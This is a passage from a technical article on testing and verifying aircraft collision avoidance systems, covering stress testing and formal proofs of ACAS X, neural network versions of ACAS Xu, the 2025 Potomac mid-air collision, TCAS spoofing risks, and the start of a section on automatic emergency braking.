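The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, and the testers could not read or set its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random seed, which is the starting number for the formula that generates its "random" numbers. The same seeds therefore always produce the same encounter. The algorithm picks a new seed for each simulated second. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the encounter and replays the seeds up to that point.

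It chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The tree records which seeds the algorithm has tried at each moment and how well they turned out. At each point it has already visited, the algorithm either tries a new seed or reuses the one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average total reward after choosing seed x at point s, N(s) is the number of times the algorithm has visited that point, and N(s, x) is the number of times it has chosen that seed there. The second term favours rarely tried seeds, and the constant c sets how strongly. Once the encounter goes beyond the recorded tree, the algorithm picks seeds at random until the encounter ends, then uses the result to update the averages along the path.

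The method needs very little access to the system, but seeds give only crude control over an aircraft. Seed 4,812 might produce a gentle left turn and seed 4,813 a steep climb, so the algorithm cannot make a turn slightly tighter by changing the seed slightly. It can only keep a promising start to an encounter and try different continuations.

### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues gave every aircraft the same collision avoidance system and perfect sensors. Pilots always obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew when there was no advisory, and it could still change their turns and airspeed while they followed a vertical advisory.

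The researchers also ran a differential version, which looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Two simulators receive the same seeds, one running ACAS X and the other TCAS. The algorithm receives the bonus for an NMAC under ACAS X and loses the same amount for an NMAC under TCAS. Its score also rises when the aircraft pass closer together under ACAS X and further apart under TCAS. The encounters can diverge once the two systems give different advice, even though the seeds are the same.

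| Search | Starting encounters | Search iterations for each | NMACs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS Xa, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS Xa fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 in 27,000 saved paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails, ACAS Xa does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 in 27,000 saved paths, from 22 encounters |

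The 18% in the first row is the share of 100 encounters in which the search found an NMAC, not a failure rate. The starting positions came from a model of encounters likely to lead to an NMAC, and the algorithm then made 2,000 attempts to cause one in each encounter. In the other 82, an NMAC may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it. With the same computing time on a laptop, random sampling found no NMACs.

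Most of the two-aircraft failures had more than one cause, and several depended on timing. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the pilot of the higher aircraft. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before he responded, so he began his climb from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the reversal came too late because of the pilot's delay. Other failures involved tight turns, which make it harder to estimate when the aircraft will meet, or sudden climbs or descents just before the aircraft passed each other.

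If ACAS X alerted earlier in case a pilot suddenly climbed towards passing traffic, it would issue more needless advisories in ordinary encounters. Lee and colleagues also think their model makes such manoeuvres too likely, because it leaves out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots about nearby aircraft before an advisory.

The three-aircraft search found a coordination problem. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs, so one aircraft can receive "do not climb" from a second and "do not descend" from a third. Normally it stays level while the other two go around it. In some encounters, however, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system told them to fly at the same vertical rate. They followed the instruction and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

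In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues report that the differential search took three hours per encounter on one processor. The 2,700 encounters therefore needed about 8,100 hours of computing. The ACAS X team already knew that a pilot who accelerated hard against an advisory could cause an NMAC, so the researchers added a large penalty to steer the search away from such cases.

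Many of the remaining failures involved an aircraft turning while climbing or descending very fast. In some of them, TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting earlier than ACAS X, which waits longer to avoid needless alerts. When the researchers reversed the search to look for TCAS failures, they found encounters in which the pilots' delays caused the aircraft to cross altitude three times, because each response came after the situation had changed.

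The searches found 39 failures for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues found this reassuring because ordinary simulation also favours ACAS X, but the comparison is weak evidence because neither search sampled encounters at their natural frequency. They reported probability densities for many of the failures, ranging from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ in the differential experiments. These densities help to rank failures, but they are not probabilities of an NMAC and cannot be added up to give a risk ratio. The searches were mainly useful for giving the developers specific encounters to examine, and Lee and colleagues say the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

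Because the search assumed perfect sensors and fixed delays, it also could not have found Stroeve's slow pilot or the altimeter errors that changed which advisory a pilot received. To look for those, testers would have to add sensor errors and response times to the disturbances and give each a realistic probability.

### A 97% failure rate for small drones

Researchers at NASA have applied stress testing to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Because these aircraft are smaller, they must come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically for an encounter to count as a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and found that it performed much better. They also argue that independent testers should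 not have to specify where to search, since their job is to find unexpected problems.

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) reports that an adversarial policy caused a failure 97% of the time. The policy controlled the pilot commands for turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration. The simulated drones could accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity (g/2). When the collision avoidance system gave an advisory, the pilots obeyed after one second, turning at 3 degrees per second or accelerating vertically at g/4 to g/3.

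An opponent that can accelerate at g/2 may out-manoeuvre a drone that responds at g/4. The NASA slides do not state whether the policy controlled one drone or both, or how many encounters the 97% is based on. The figure is therefore almost no guide to how often ACAS sXu would fail in ordinary traffic. It is more relevant to the threat from a hostile drone pilot, who could choose similar manoeuvres but would probably not know the other drone's exact position or be able to practise the encounter thousands of times.

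A policy like this can also help estimate how likely failure is in ordinary conditions. Lipkis and Agogino mix the normal disturbances with disturbances shifted towards those the policy would choose, then correct for the shift by importance sampling. They tried this on a runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million weighted samples gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million ordinary samples would almost certainly have contained no failures. In an aircraft encounter, which is far more complex, the estimate could be too low if the policy had learned only some of the ways to fail.

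### Proving which advisories are safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied the same version of the ACAS Xa table that Lee and colleagues used for their two- and three-aircraft searches. They modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as issuing an advisory. They worked out the full set of positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, instead of simulating encounters.

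For an advisory to climb, they first calculate the lowest path an obedient pilot can take. Suppose that the pilot responds at once, the aircraft's vertical speed is v₀, the advisory asks for v₁, and the pilot accelerates at a. At time t, the aircraft will have gained at least

v₀t + at²/2

while its vertical speed is still increasing, and

v₁t − (v₁ − v₀)²/(2a)

after it reaches v₁. The advisory is safe if, at every moment when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path.

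For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and an intruder will come within 500 feet horizontally in 20 seconds. With an acceleration of g/4, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft will be at least 461 feet higher by then. The advisory is therefore safe against any intruder in level flight that starts less than 361 feet above it. The advisory is still safe if the pilot climbs faster than required.

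Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that no NMAC can occur if every advisory meets conditions like this. They also proved a version that allows for a delay, during which the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction. The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. It doesn't depend on the contents of the ACAS X table, so engineers can use the same conditions to check later versions.

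The researchers then compared the conditions with the table. ACAS Xa stores its numbers in two smaller tables and combines them in flight. There are 698,819 combinations of horizontal distance and motion, and 928,125 combinations of heights, vertical speeds and advisory states, which makes 648,591,384,375 situations. The proof had reduced each check to simple arithmetic, so a computer could check every situation.

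With a three-second pilot delay, the analysis found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, which are situations where the table's choice failed the safety conditions but another advisory would have met them. These made up 2.3% of the situations checked. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because in some of them no available advisory met the conditions. With no pilot delay, counterexamples made up 2.4%.

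In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. If both continue, they will cross in altitude before then and be more than 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends to about 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting height, and they pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, so the developers began to improve the timing calculations.

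Some counterexamples are much less clear. In one, ACAS X issues no advisory and the aircraft eventually pass with a vertical separation of 99.84 feet, two inches less than the NMAC limit. In many others, ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later, but the proof assumed the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. The 2.3% is a share of table entries, not of flights, and the entries are closer together in more dangerous situations. It cannot be converted into a collision risk without knowing how often aircraft reach those situations.

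The check also covered only the points stored in the table. Between those points, ACAS X blends the neighbouring scores, so it can give an advisory that it would not give at any of the neighbouring points. The analysis also left out later adjustments for the ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of using their safety conditions in ACAS X. Engineers could add a large penalty for unsafe advisories when they calculate the table, have the system apply the penalty during flight, or have a separate program check each advisory and replace any that are unsafe. The last option gives the strongest guarantee, but it requires an extra component that can overrule the optimised table.

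Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, accounted for follow-up advisories. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, objected that earlier analyses had severely restricted how the intruder could move, and modelled the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. This matters because the 2015 proof had excluded turns, which played a part in many of the failures that stress testing found.

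### Networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advisories, and its table is much bigger. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the original calculations take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it was still over 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space.

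Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of a possible previous advisory, of which there are five, and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 units and takes five numbers as input: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then chooses a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

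These networks became a standard test for verification methods, partly because they are so small. Engineers can also use distances and angles to state what an ACAS Xu network ought to do. This is harder for a network that reads road signs from a camera, because it has thousands of inputs and it is difficult to write down which combinations of pixels show a stop sign.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote one such property: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must command a turn. Let ρ be the distance, θ the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, and ψ the difference between their headings. For distances between limits ρ₁ and ρ₂ and a small angle ε, the property is

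if ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂, |θ| ≤ ε and |ψ| ≥ π − ε, then N(ρ, θ, ψ, v, w) ≠ "clear of conflict",

where N is the network's choice and v and w are the two speeds, each within its own range. The property covers infinitely many inputs, so no amount of ordinary testing can establish it.

A solver searches for a counterexample, in this case an input within the limits that gives "clear of conflict". The property holds if the solver proves that none exists. Any counterexample it finds gives engineers a specific failure to examine.

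The problem is hard because each unit in the network can be on or off. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), which is 0 when the unit is off and z when it is on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver cannot try them all.

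Solvers avoid most of this work by first calculating the range of z for each unit. If z is always positive within the limits of the property, the unit is always on and needs no further attention. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the solver can temporarily replace the unit with a looser condition. The output y must be at least 0 and at least z, and no greater than

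u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle that contains every output the unit can produce and some it cannot. If the solver finds no exception even with these extra outputs allowed, the real network has none. Otherwise, it picks a unit, considers the "on" and "off" cases separately, and tries again.

Suppose two units both receive the same z, between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other, so the difference is always zero. When z = 0, the triangle allows each output to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the solver can only conclude that the difference is at most 0.5. If it splits the problem, both outputs equal z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so the difference is zero in each case.

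Reluplex, which Christensen and colleagues describe as the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks, postpones such splits for as long as it can. Its developers used it to check ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks, proving most of them and finding inputs that violated others. The worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a method that works for 300 units may be impractical for a large vision model.

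### Robustness certificates

Writing useful properties is hard when nobody can say exactly what a network should do. A local robustness certificate only has to show that the network's answer stays the same for every change to a given input up to a set size. Size can be measured as the largest change in any one of the input's values, or in some other way. As with other properties, a solver can produce the certificate by searching for an exception and showing that none exists.

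Another method, which takes less computation, uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the network's preferred advisory scores 8 points better than the next best, and each 100 feet of error in the intruder's position can change each score by at most 2 points. The lead can then shrink by at most 4 points per 100 feet, so errors of less than 200 feet cannot change the advisory. The method may underestimate the error needed to change the advisory, because it assumes that the scores always change as fast as possible and in opposite directions.

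In collision avoidance, a certificate shows that sensor errors up to a certain size will not change the network's advisory, but the advisory may still be wrong. A network that recommends turning towards the intruder can be certified to keep recommending it even under large sensor errors.

Even a good network cannot have large certificates everywhere. The best turn has to change direction somewhere between an intruder slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, and close to that boundary even a tiny error will change the advisory. Engineers have to judge whether both advisories are acceptable there. Both may be safe, but frequent switching between them can be dangerous.

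### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A property of a single output does not determine what the system will do next. Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and the network commands a strong left turn, then a strong right turn one second later, and keeps alternating. It always commands a turn, so it satisfies the property Bak and Tran quote. But a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees in a second, and the next turn cancels it. An aircraft flying at 600 feet per second would move only about 314 feet sideways in 20 seconds, which is not enough to avoid an NMAC if the intruder flies straight and at the same altitude.

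Verifying the whole encounter requires a closed-loop proof. The network's advisory changes the aircraft's path, the new path changes the network's inputs, and the cycle repeats every second. The proof must show that no possible sequence leads to an NMAC. This is much harder than checking one output, because the previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks is used next.

Bak and Tran work backwards. They start with all possible positions, headings and speeds in an NMAC and divide them into small groups. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the cases in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeat this step, going back one second at a time. If they run out of possible earlier positions, that group is unreachable. If they reach a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles),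 where the system has not yet become active, they have found a complete route to an NMAC.

Bak and Tran make the calculation possible by rounding positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the networks. The networks then have a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can run every one, whatever the network's structure. A failure in the rounded system may be caused by the rounding, so they repeat the analysis with finer rounding until they either prove that the rounded system is safe or find a failure that also occurs without rounding.

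They found such failures in the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience, ideal turns, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, so the collisions cannot be blamed on a slow pilot or an unpredictable intruder. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove that the rounded system was safe. That guarantee would apply to a real aircraft only if its software used the same rounding and the other assumptions held.

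Closed-loop proofs have succeeded for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes a proof of safety for two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu. In the horizontal system, both aircraft fly at a fixed 200 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran considered speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks under different conditions, and neither covers the finished ACAS Xu standard.

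### Correcting every error in the network

In their 2026 work, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center make sure that a network gives the same advice as the table it replaces, rather than attempting a closed-loop proof. They use the open-source horizontal and vertical systems as examples.

They run the network on every point in the table and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct advisory in a second, smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the software uses the stored advisory if the current input is in the safety net, and otherwise runs the network. A poor network can still pass, because its mistakes only make the safety net larger. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the points. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

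This guarantees exact agreement at every point in the table, but not between the points. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu also covered the space between them. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check that the network's possible advisories agreed with the table's throughout each box. If a solver could not confirm this, they put the box in the safety net. However, they checked only aircraft at the same altitude and one fixed pair of speeds. Christensen and colleagues could cover many more combinations because running a network once at each point takes much less computation than proving agreement throughout a box.

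Agreement with the table lets engineers who already trust it reuse much of the evidence for it, but also preserves the table's mistakes. A safety net built from the version of ACAS Xa that Jeannin and colleagues studied would reproduce "do not climb" in the encounter where continuing to climb would have been safer. The open-source tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than the full specifications for ACAS Xa and Xu, so checking every point may be much harder for a system that airlines or drone operators would use.

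## Washington, 2025: a mid-air collision at low altitude and false collision alerts

The tests described so far mostly examine collision avoidance systems when they are fully active. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. They were below the height at which the jet's TCAS gives resolution advisories. About a month later, crews approaching the same airport received alerts about aircraft that were not there. TCAS and the control tower's alerting software are conventional programs, but a learned system could fail in the same ways, because its designers may also switch it off in some conditions and it may also receive false inputs that look normal.

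### A helicopter route 75 feet below the approach

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the collision in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south. The controller asked the crew to circle to runway 33 instead, to leave a longer gap between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. The circling approach took the jet across the Potomac. The helicopter was following a charted route down the river's eastern bank, and the route's maximum altitude was 200 feet.

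A helicopter at 200 feet over the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct path to runway 33. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the river or the airliner came in low. The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, although most of the Army pilots interviewed believed that staying below the altitude limit would keep them clear of airliners.

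In practice, controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Visual separation has no minimum distance. Without it, the controllers would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, which would have delayed traffic at a crowded airport.

On a clear night, about two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airliners approaching. The word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's radio, so the crew did not learn that the jet would leave the line of aircraft heading for runway 1. The instructor pilot replied that they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller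 told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction and blocked most of it.

The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. It was hard to spot earlier because two aircraft on a collision course barely move in each other's windscreens, and city lights surrounded the helicopter until the last ten seconds. In a model the NTSB cites, the chance of spotting another aircraft at a closing speed of 120 knots, even in daylight, does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before a collision, and these two aircraft were closing at about 200 knots.

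### Altimeter errors within tolerance

The aircraft collided at 278 feet, well above the helicopter's 200-foot limit. The helicopter crew probably believed they were below the limit because their barometric altimeters, which work out height from air pressure, read about 100 feet too low.

The altimeters did not have to be faulty for this to happen. Air pushed down by the rotor raises the pressure at the helicopter's sensors, and the fittings for external fuel tanks add to the effect. For a helicopter with those fittings flying at 100 knots, the Army estimated an error of 50 feet from airflow and 20 to 45 feet from the instrument itself. Warm weather on the day of the Army's test added another 36 feet, for a total of 106 to 131 feet. Every component was within its specification. (The night of the accident was colder, so the 36 feet would not have applied.)

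Army standards also allow pilots to stray up to 100 feet from their intended altitude. Comparing these tolerances with the 75-foot gap would have revealed the problem without a simulator. The problem was also visible in the traffic records, where 260 of 523 helicopter flights along that stretch between January 2024 and January 2025 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

The right-hand altimeter also supplies the height that the helicopter's transponder sends to other aircraft. The jet's TCAS therefore probably used a height for the helicopter that was about 100 feet too low, an error as large as the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). More readings would not have reduced the error, because it was nearly the same each time. Stroeve's objection to adding altimeter errors only after a simulation applies to errors of this kind.

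### Warnings given and warnings missed

The NTSB reconstructed the warnings that each crew and the controller received, and simulated the warnings that other equipment would have given. Some of the simulated warnings rely on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-navigation positions about once a second. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its transponder was set incorrectly. Radar could still track it, however, and ground stations relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B receivers.

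| Seconds before the collision | Warning | Given on the night? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Spoken alert from an ADS-B display in the jet, with direction and distance | No, the jet had no such display |
| 48 | Alert from the traffic app on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Possibly on screen, but their helmets could not receive the sound |
| 35 | Second alert from an ADS-B display in the jet | No |
| About 27 | Traffic advisory from ACAS Xa in the jet | No, the jet had TCAS |
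| 26 | Conflict alert in the control tower | Yes |
| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory in the jet | Yes |

Once a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, TCAS gives only traffic advisories, which prompt the crew to look for another aircraft but don't include instructions for avoiding it. The jet was at about 450 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". Below 400 feet, the warning would have appeared only on a screen.

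The airline's manual told pilots to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. When the advisory came, the captain was turning to line up with the runway, and the first officer was checking the approach and watching another aircraft take off. The display would have shown a symbol one mile ahead and 200 feet below, but the helicopter would still have been hard to find among the lights. Many of the airline's pilots did not know the altitude below which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories. A pilot who doesn't know this may take the absence of a resolution advisory as a sign that the traffic is not dangerous.

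The NTSB found that TCAS had operated as designed. The system's requirements left this part of the flight without resolution advisories. The NTSB mainly blamed the route, the FAA's failure to review it and act on known risks, and overreliance on visual separation, along with errors and high workload in the tower and the helicopter. It also listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

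### Why the advisories stop near the ground

Early versions of TCAS could not tell whether an aircraft was in the air or waiting beside the runway. Arriving crews received advisories about aircraft on the ground, so the designers blocked all advisories below a set height. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the FAA never changed the limits. TCAS also has a slightly higher limit below which it blocks advisories to descend, since following one could bring the aircraft too close to the ground.

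Nuisance alerts are still a problem. TCAS can't detect that a pilot has the other aircraft in sight and plans to pass close by, so it often gives advisories during visual separation. From October 2021 to December 2024, airliners and helicopters around Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, or roughly 15,000 times in total, without colliding. If even a tenth of these encounters had produced an advisory, crews would have received about 1,500, many of them during landing. Abandoning a landing adds to a pilot's workload and puts the aircraft back into busy airspace.

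In the half hour before the collision, the control tower's conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. It went off five separate times in the final 18 minutes. The system uses three algorithms, some of which predict where the aircraft are going while others check how close they are now. Controllers see and hear the same warning whichever algorithm sets it off, so they have to judge for themselves how serious it is.

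The controller responded about six seconds after the last of these alerts began, once he had finished talking to another helicopter. He asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. He did not issue a safety alert to either crew, and the NTSB listed this among the causes of the accident.

A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, examined 607 conflict alerts at 22 air traffic control facilities. Controllers near airports took no action on 44% of them. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. The NTSB gives an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances. It recommends alerts that show how severe a conflict is, which could help controllers respond faster to the worst conflicts without suppressing the other alerts.

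### Would advisories at 300 feet have helped?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. ACAS Xa would have given an earlier traffic advisory, but no resolution advisory because it has the same height limits as TCAS. When the researchers lowered the limit to 300 feet, TCAS cut the probability of an NMAC by more than 65% and ACAS Xa by more than 90%, compared with TCAS at its present limits.

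These percentages apply to this one encounter. The researchers ran it at least 100 times for each set-up, with different surveillance errors. They assumed that pilots would follow every resolution advisory, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The published results do not show how many extra advisories a limit of 300 feet would cause in ordinary traffic. The NTSB therefore recommends that the FAA first study whether it can safely lower the limits and, if so, require aircraft to carry the modified system.

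The researchers also tested a draft of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters. With ACAS Xr in the helicopter and unmodified TCAS in the jet, the probability of an NMAC fell by more than 50%. The current design tracks traffic but does not alert when the helicopter is below 200 feet. The helicopter was above that height partly because its crew had exceeded the route's altitude limit. If they had kept to the limit, ACAS Xr would often not have alerted. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if the system can alert down to 100 feet.

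The NTSB asks RTCA, the American aviation standards body, to finish the ACAS Xr standard, and asks the FAA to require ACAS Xr in all helicopters that fly in the airspace around the busiest airports. It also wants new and existing airliners to carry ACAS X. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but the NTSB reports that no operator has yet deployed the system. The NTSB also recommends that traffic advisories announce where the other aircraft is, and that ADS-B displays with audible alerts be required in airspace where aircraft must already broadcast their positions.

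An overall risk ratio can hide a gap like the one near the ground. Let q be the share of potential NMACs that occur below the height limit, and r the risk ratio above it. If the system prevents none of those below the limit, the overall risk ratio is

q + (1 − q) × r.

If q is 10% and r is 0.125, the figure for TCAS against an unequipped aircraft, the overall ratio is 0.21. A new system that halves r lowers the overall ratio only to 0.16, because nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk is then below the limit. The true q may be quite different, and traffic advisories probably prevent some of the low-altitude cases. But a validation plan has to include encounters in which the system is silent by design and report them separately, or improvements elsewhere will make the system look better near the ground than it is.

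### Testing how pilots respond

The benefit of a lower limit depends on what a crew can do at 300 or 400 feet. The NTSB had two of the airline's crews fly the approach in a simulator and rate their workload from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (too high to continue). The crews gave ratings of 2 and 1 for the straight approach to runway 1. The crew with less experience of the circling approach to runway 33 gave it ratings of 5 and 7 when flying it with the radio traffic from the night of the accident playing.

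The investigators then triggered a traffic advisory at roughly the point where the accident crew had received theirs. They had told the pilots in advance to spend five seconds looking for the traffic. When one captain looked back, he found that the aircraft was too high and decided to abandon the landing. The other said he had looked to the right only because he already knew about the accident.

The two crews knew that an alert was coming, so their reactions do not show how quickly an unprepared crew would respond. The simulator also did not reproduce that night's gusty wind. A fuller test would use many more crews, mix approaches with and without alerts, and not tell the crews which to expect. It would also include resolution advisories at the proposed lower heights. Lincoln Laboratory assumed a five-second response in its estimates, so measured response times would show how much of the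 90% reduction is likely in practice.

### Aircraft that were not there

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National received TCAS alerts about nearby aircraft when there were none. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment on a radio band that TCAS uses. He also said the FAA had warned them about the risk of interference. If his account is right, the false alerts were unintentional.

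Someone could also create false traffic on purpose. In a laboratory, researchers used false radio signals to make TCAS respond to aircraft that did not exist, and they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. On 21 January 2025, eight days before the collision, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It covers versions up to and including 7.1 and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. The advisory describes two weaknesses: TCAS relies on inputs it cannot authenticate to make safety decisions, and an outsider can change a setting. According to CISA, an attacker could manipulate safety systems or stop them from working.

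An attack would be difficult to carry out. Shift5, a company that sells security products for aircraft, says that it would take sophisticated equipment and very specific conditions, and that the researchers have no sign of anyone having done it. Shift5 could benefit commercially from concern about such attacks, so its caution carries some weight. But the lack of known attacks doesn't establish how likely future ones are, because an attacker chooses when to act.

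False information can also enter through satellite navigation. Jamming can remove an aircraft's position and spoofing can shift it, and the aircraft may then broadcast the wrong position in an otherwise normal ADS-B message. ACAS X guards against this by checking ADS-B reports against replies from the other aircraft's transponder, as Katz and colleagues and the NTSB both describe.

ACAS X can measure the distance to another aircraft without satellites by timing its transponder's reply. A radio signal takes about 12.4 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back. If an aircraft's ADS-B position puts it five nautical miles away, its reply should take about 62 microseconds, not counting a fixed delay in the transponder. A reply after 37 microseconds means it is only three nautical miles away. ACAS X can then discard the ADS-B position and use the transponder replies alone.

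Displays that depend entirely on ADS-B have no such check. The NTSB has proposed requiring these displays, which would give many more pilots an early warning, such as the one 59 seconds before the collision in the NTSB's simulation. However, the warning would be least reliable where satellite interference is common. Tests should therefore include interference that affects many aircraft at once, because a simulator that gives each aircraft an independent error will miss this case.

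Comparing two sources does not help if both are false and agree. Testers need to generate false aircraft with plausible heights, speeds and distances, and check whether the system issues advisories against them. The most dangerous cases are probably those in which avoiding a false aircraft sends the crew towards a real one. Pilots should not be expected to tell false aircraft from real ones, because airlines train them to follow resolution advisories promptly, even against a controller's instructions. If the FAA lowers the height limit to 300 feet, false advisories could also reach crews at that height, so the tests for that change should include them.

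## Automatic emergency braking in darkness, rain and glare

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to find pedestrians and most cars with its own sensors. Aircraft collision avoidance gets much of its information from the other aircraft's transponder, but pedestrians and most cars send no such signal. In AEB, a learned model typically recognises objects in the camera image, while conventional code often handles the radar and the decision to brake.

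### From image to braking

The camera's model marks each vehicle or person in the image. The radar measures how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching, but its resolution is so coarse that a stopped car can look much like a bridge or a metal sign. Tracking software links the detections over time, so that a single stray reading does not trigger the brakes. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. An object 30 metres ahead, approaching at 15 metres per second, is two seconds away. As this time shrinks, the system first warns the driver and then, if necessary, brakes.

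A camera can also estimate the time to collision from how fast an object grows in the image:

time to collision = size in the image ÷ rate of growth.

If a pedestrian's image grows from 50 to 52 pixels in a tenth of a second, it is growing at 20 pixels per second, and dividing 52 by 20 puts the collision 2.6 seconds away. If a blurred edge shifts the second measurement by one pixel, the estimate becomes 5.1 seconds (at 51 pixels) or 1.8 seconds (at 53). The system therefore needs several clear frames for a reliable estimate, and darkness and rain make clear frames less common.

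The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, μ is the grip between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.8 seconds and a grip of 0.75, the car travels 14 metres before braking and 22 metres while braking. The table compares a pedestrian whom the system recognises at 60 metres by day with one whom it recognises at 30 metres at night.

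| Road | Distance needed to stop | Recognised at 60 m | Recognised at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (grip 0.75) | 36 m | Stops 24 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 21 mph |
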